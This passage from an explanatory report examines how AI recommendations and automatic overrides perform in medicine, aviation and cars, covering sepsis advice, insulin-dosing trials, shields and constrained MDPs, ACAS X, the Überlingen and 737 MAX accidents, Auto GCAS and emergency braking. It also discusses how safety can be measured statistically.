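None of these estimates accounts for how clinicians respond to a recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied both the quality of an AI system's recommendations and clinicians' responses to them in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first evaluated the recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases.

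In a preregistered experiment, they then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three kinds of advice. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians given a less prescriptive kind of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9%, significantly less often than those given the simple recommendation.

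An experiment that forced physicians to comply would have measured the 31.8% but not how they used the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians selectively adapted and improved weak recommendations, and think that seeing one probably prompted them to reconsider their own assessment. The adherence formula from earlier sections doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that physicians either follow the advice or make their usual choice, at random. Their rate of choosing the best treatment would then lie between 31.8% and their unaided rate, so matching the observed result would require an unaided rate of at least 56.3%.

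These percentages compare physicians with the recommendations and with each other, so they don't show how much the advice helped compared with no advice. All six decisions were complex, and the system was known to be weak in such cases. In routine cases, where its recommendations were better, a physician who adapts them might make them worse. The experiment also measured only choices, so it can't show whether patients would have lived longer.

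### Insulin advice tested on patients

Insulin is easier to study in patients than sepsis treatment, because blood glucose responds within hours and frequent measurements can reveal a bad dose early. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a program, RL-DITR, that learns by trying doses on a model of the patient. Its developers tested it in stages, from simulation to hospital use. In one stage, the program did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians in a blinded review and a comparison of dose errors.

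A trial reported in 2023 tested the program in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level. The trial had no comparison group, so the effect of the program can't be separated from that of hospital meals, closer attention or other treatment. With 16 patients, the trial could also easily have missed a rare harm. If a dangerous event happens to one patient in 20, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 patients will have it.

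*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week randomised trial of a different program in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes. Half received weekly dose recommendations through an app, and the others used a calculator that did not adapt to them. Both groups had glucose sensors. HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the recommendations and from 8.6% to 8.5% without them. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.75. Without the comparison group, it would have appeared to be about 0.5 points. The program uses Bayesian statistics rather than reinforcement learning to update its estimates for each patient, but it also advises someone who makes the final decision.

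*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a test of iNCDSS, a machine-learning program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients treated with its help had glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior endocrinologists set. The difference was 2.7 points (interval −2.7 to 8.0), which met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists but doesn't establish that the program was better.

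*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports that physicians in that trial widely accepted the program's advice and were satisfied with its doses and the time it saved. Because acceptance was high, the result mostly reflects the program's own doses. The trial compared physicians using the program with physicians alone. It had no group in which the program set doses without review, so it can't show whether the physicians' checks improved the treatment.

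## Measuring safety in warnings and automatic overrides

Average reward can rise while accidents become more common. Suppose a driver receives a reward of 10 per trip, a crash subtracts 10,000, and one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. The average reward is then 9.9. A machine makes every trip quicker, which adds 0.5, but its occasional mistakes triple the crash rate. Crashes now lower the average by 0.3 instead of 0.1, so it rises to 10.2, and a program that maximises average reward will use the machine. The designer has to choose the penalty for a crash, and the program would stop using the machine only if that penalty were more than 25,000.

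### Keeping safety separate from reward

A *constrained MDP* counts harm separately. Each step has a safety cost c as well as a reward r, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The machine then maximises

E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

If d is one crash per 100,000 trips, the machine in the example violates the safety constraint, no matter how much time it saves. The constraint has the same form as a cap on the expected number of interventions, so designers can enforce it with the same Lagrangian penalties.

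The limit applies to an average, which can hide uneven risk. If nine drivers in ten never crash and the tenth crashes once in 10,000 trips, the group just meets the limit. A program that learns by trial and error may also exceed the limit before it finds out where the danger is.

A *shield* checks each action before it happens. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines it as a system that monitors another decision-maker and overrides an action only if the action would lead to a breach of a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that the shield depends on the rule and on a simplified model of the environment, but not on how the learning program works. A shield could therefore also monitor a person.

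Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the shield checks ten times a second, it can let the driver hold speed as long as at least 25 metres will be left at the next check, and brake otherwise. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, stopping takes 50 metres. A shield that assumes a dry road will brake too late, and the car will hit the lorry at about 50 km/h.

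According to the 2017 paper, the main drawback of shields is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The paper argues that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation.

### Four things to count

A safety test needs more than a count of accidents. Suppose that, in a million trips, 100 would end in a crash without the machine, and that the right intervention could prevent all of them:

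| Measure | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions | Preventable crashes that the machine fails to prevent | 10 |
| Needless interventions | Interventions on trips that would have been safe anyway | 1,000 |
| Harmful overrides | Needless interventions that cause a crash themselves | 1 |
| Accidents | All crashes with the machine switched on | 11 |

The accident rate falls from 100 to 11 per million trips. The machine acts needlessly on only one trip in 1,000, but danger is so rare that these cases make up 1,000 of its 1,090 interventions, or 92%. Almost every driver who experiences an intervention will have experienced a needless one, and may learn to ignore the machine or switch it off.

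Only the accident rate comes directly from records. The other three measures depend on what would have happened otherwise, so researchers often simulate the same situation twice, with the machine on and off. Aviation researchers call a near-collision the machine fails to prevent "unresolved" and one it causes "induced".

### What a clean record can support

If the true accident rate is p per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no accident in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%. For 3,000 trials,

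(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 3,000 trials without an accident support only the statement that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would still pass such a test one time in 20.

If n trips produce no crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/n. A researcher therefore needs about 300,000 trips without a crash to support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the crash rate of the driver in the first example. If a crash occurs, the researcher needs more trips. The trips also have to resemble real use, since 300,000 trips on dry roads don't measure the crash rate on wet ones.

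### How engineers compute ACAS X

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). In the last minute before a possible collision, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as a large set of hand-written rules. The system projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines and searches for the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation, assuming that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds.

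Its successor, ACAS X, replaces these rules with a table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how engineers compute the table from an MDP. In September 2018, the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

The version that gives vertical advice has five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The machine's actions are the pieces of advice it can give, or giving none. The transition probabilities allow for random accelerations by both aircraft and for delays in the pilot's response.

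The penalties balance safety against disturbance. In an early version that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert, 0.009 for strengthening it and 0.01 for reversing it. If we ignore later changes of advice, a first alert is therefore worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

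Dynamic programming then fills in the table with the expected cost of each action in each state, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision as in the earlier warning example. With as many as 10 million states, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012.

ACAS X is optimised from a model rather than by trial and error, and its table doesn't change during a flight. But engineers repeatedly revised the penalties after seeing how the resulting advice performed in simulation. Katz and colleagues report that this process took 15 months.

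In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for staying silent and 0.055 for advising a climb, so the machine advised a descent. TCAS gave the same advice six seconds later, too late to prevent a near-collision.

Waiting can also be the best action. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, because early advice might have to be reversed. The machine also gives no alert when a collision is so close that no pilot could respond in time.

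During a flight, the sensors give only an approximate position. ACAS X therefore computes a probability for each possible state and averages the table's costs, weighted by those probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is above, the costs for that case get a weight of 70%.

### Pilots who respond late or not at all

In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's model, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a first alert has a 1/6 chance of doing so each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. The chance of no response after ten such opportunities is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. The model therefore uses one response probability to represent both slow pilots and those who never respond before the aircraft pass.

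The state records the current advice and the advice the pilot is following, which may differ. In one version of the model, a pilot who is descending when the advice changes to "climb" continues to descend with probability 3/4 each second. The resulting table reverses its advice in more situations, to allow for this delay. Because the machine can't directly observe whether the pilot is complying, it uses Bayes' rule to infer this from the aircraft's vertical speed.

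Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the effect of this model on half a million simulated encounters:

| Advice computed for | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, punctual pilots | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, variable pilots | Encounters with an alert, variable pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual pilots | 5.8 | 14.0 | 11.5% |
| Variable pilots | 5.9 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| TCAS rules | 11.3 | 26.9 | 47.5% |

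Advice computed for pilots who always respond on time led to 142% more near-collisions when response times varied. Allowing for this variation when computing the advice prevented most of that increase and made almost no difference to safety when pilots did respond on time, but it produced slightly more alerts. However, the simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots' response times varied exactly as modeled.

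Real pilots depart from the standard five-second response in many ways. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, cites an analysis of radar data from around 20 large US airports. Excluding approaches to parallel runways, pilots in that analysis responded to 62% of advisories to climb or descend.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories in Europe in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* and found that the compliance rate depends heavily on how compliance is defined. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed only 38% of advisories by one standard. A more lenient standard allows time to react and change the aircraft's vertical speed. Stroeve reports that, by this standard, pilots ignored or opposed 10% of first advisories and responded too weakly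 to another 31%.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when the pilot is advised to descend at 1,500. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then manoeuvres at the expected rate, the aircraft will be descending at only about 450 feet per minute eight seconds after the advice. The strict standard counts this as a failure, although the pilot responded as the designers assumed.

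Pilots may also refuse some advisories because they have better information. In a survey that Stroeve cites, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft (45%). Another 11% of the reasons concerned closeness to the ground. These refusals weren't necessarily safe, since a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

### Judging the advice in simulated encounters

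Engineers judge the system mainly by its *risk ratio* and its alert rate. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The alert rate is how often the system interrupts pilots, especially when there is no real danger. A system could improve either measure by making the other worse.

In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, and ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. These aircraft fly close together on purpose, which the optimisation could not account for because its model did not include such approaches.

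Stroeve summarises later European validation of ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners. The validation found that ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% compared with TCAS if all pilots complied, and by 47% if one crew did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

To include non-compliance, validation studies commonly use the formula

P(R) = R × P(all respond) + (1 − R) × P(one crew does not)

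where R is the probability of a response and P is the probability of a near-collision. Suppose that, of the encounters that would otherwise end in a near-collision, 2% still do if everyone responds and 20% do if one crew doesn't. With R = 0.9, the total is 3.8%. Halving the first figure with a better machine lowers it to 2.9%, and so does raising R to 0.95 with the same machine. Stroeve's own simulations, which used more varied pilots, found that pilots who don't respond matter far more than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

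Stroeve also found that when aircraft were changing their vertical speed, sensor errors increased the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. A small error in altitude could change the sequence of advice and lead to a very different outcome. One possible reason for the larger increase is that engineers had tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that did not consistently include sensor errors. Stroeve used a development version and a limited set of encounters, so the finding doesn't show which system is safer overall.

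Very rare failures are hard to measure even in simulation. Katz and colleagues note that if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, researchers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably. Importance sampling reduces this number by generating dangerous encounters more often and then correcting for how often they actually occur.

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to test these systems. In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. This gives engineers specific failures to fix, but it doesn't estimate the accident rate or show that no other failures exist.

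Test flights can't provide enough encounters to show that failures are very rare. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters. Even with no failures, these could have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 93. The team used them to check the simulator, collect pilots' opinions and find faults. It then tested the system on ordinary flights for nine months and changed its alerts as a result.

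### Überlingen: a crew follows the controller

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, explains that an air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed, and kept descending after TCAS told them to climb and the 757 to descend.

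The 757's crew switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds after their own advisory. Fourteen seconds after that advisory, TCAS issued an instruction to descend faster. The aircraft collided 22 seconds later, while both crews were following an instruction to descend.

This accident involved no sensor fault. TCAS gave the Tupolev's crew sound advice, which they were free to refuse, but the controller told them to do the opposite. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating the practice of having only one controller work at quiet times of night.

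Katz and colleagues write that, under the current rule, pilots must put TCAS's advice ahead of the controller's, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions once they know a crew is responding to TCAS. The system therefore overrides another adviser, but the pilots still fly the aircraft.

Different advice could also have prevented the collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was not complying, it could have told the 757's crew to climb instead. The best advice for one person can depend on whether someone else follows theirs. Engineers later changed TCAS to handle this situation.

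### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

Advice can't help an unconscious pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, an American fighter jet. Pilots may do this because they faint in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) overrides the pilot. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict a crash, and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the ground. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

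This is close to a shield around a human pilot. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, includes a design rule that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Acting late helps the system follow that rule, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually have pulled up by then. But acting late also leaves little margin for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain map.

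*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. If a recovery ends while the pilot is still unconscious, no one can take back control, so the system has to keep monitoring and be ready to act again.

On its page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. These cases are strong evidence that the system can prevent deaths, but a list of successes doesn't show how often it misses a needed intervention or makes a needless one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test programme made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. If all of them succeeded, that would support a failure rate below about 1 in 530 recoveries.

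### The 737 MAX: an override that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the nose seemed to point too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found that a replacement sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The pilots could stop it briefly with switches on the control wheel, but it could start again after a five-second pause because the false reading had not changed.

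Two other switches would have cut off the electric motor that moved the tail. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. The pilots on the fatal flight did not, and their manuals hadn't told them that MCAS existed. The KNKT concluded that the designers' assumptions about how crews would respond to such a malfunction were wrong, even though those assumptions followed industry guidelines. The ACAS X simulations measured the same error, in which a system designed for pilots who respond on time becomes dangerous with real pilots.

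A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cut-off switches but then could not move the tail by hand. The records are consistent with the crew having restored electric power, after which the automatic function pushed the nose down again. Being able to cancel an override is of little use if the person can't then undo its effects.

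The US Federal Aviation Administration required changes before the aircraft could fly again, in a directive of November 2020:

| | Original design | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Two sensors, with no activation if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again while the reading stayed high | Acts once each time the reading becomes high |
| Resistance | Could move the tail further than pilots could counter with the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the column alone |

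Auto GCAS and the original MCAS could both act more than once. This is essential when an unconscious pilot is heading for a mountain, but when a sensor reading is false, the machine repeats its mistake each time the person corrects it. A designer therefore has to decide when to hand control back and what new evidence should permit another override.

### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Cars provide much more data than aircraft because car crashes are far more common. The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government share data. CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes.

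According to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 9%.

These figures come from ordinary driving, so they include the effect of any drivers paying less attention because of the system. Braking could not have prevented all of the other 48% of crashes into the vehicle ahead, so those crashes were not all failures of the system. The figures also don't show how often cars braked for no reason, because police crash reports omit needless stops that cause no crash.

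False activations could even lead a study of real-world crashes to overstate a system's benefit. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses "quasi-induced exposure", a method that compares crashes the system should prevent with crashes it shouldn't affect. Suppose the comparison crashes are those in which another driver hits the car from behind. If cars without the system have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with it have 50 of the preventable kind and 100 from behind, the estimated reduction is 50%. If needless braking then causes ten more crashes from behind, the estimate rises to about 55%, although the system has become more dangerous.

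Direct evidence on false activations is weaker. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 1.7 million Honda cars, after 278 complaints of cars braking with nothing in the way. Six of the complaints reported collisions with minor injuries. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how often it happens, because most drivers never file one and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

The US braking rule also requires tests for false activations. The car has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking sharply. These tests cover two known causes of sensor error, but passing them gives little evidence of how often a car will brake needlessly elsewhere. To support a claim of fewer than one false stop per 100,000 km, a car would have to complete about 300,000 km of representative driving without a false stop. Even at one per 100,000 km, ten million cars that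 each travel 15,000 km a year would make 1.5 million false stops annually.

Under the UN regulation, a driver can cancel a false stop. But a distracted driver who needed the system may cancel it by accident, for instance by pressing the accelerator, and a driver who recognises a false stop may have less than a second to cancel it before the car behind reaches them. If the system releases the brakes once the car has stopped, it also returns control to a driver who may only just have looked up.
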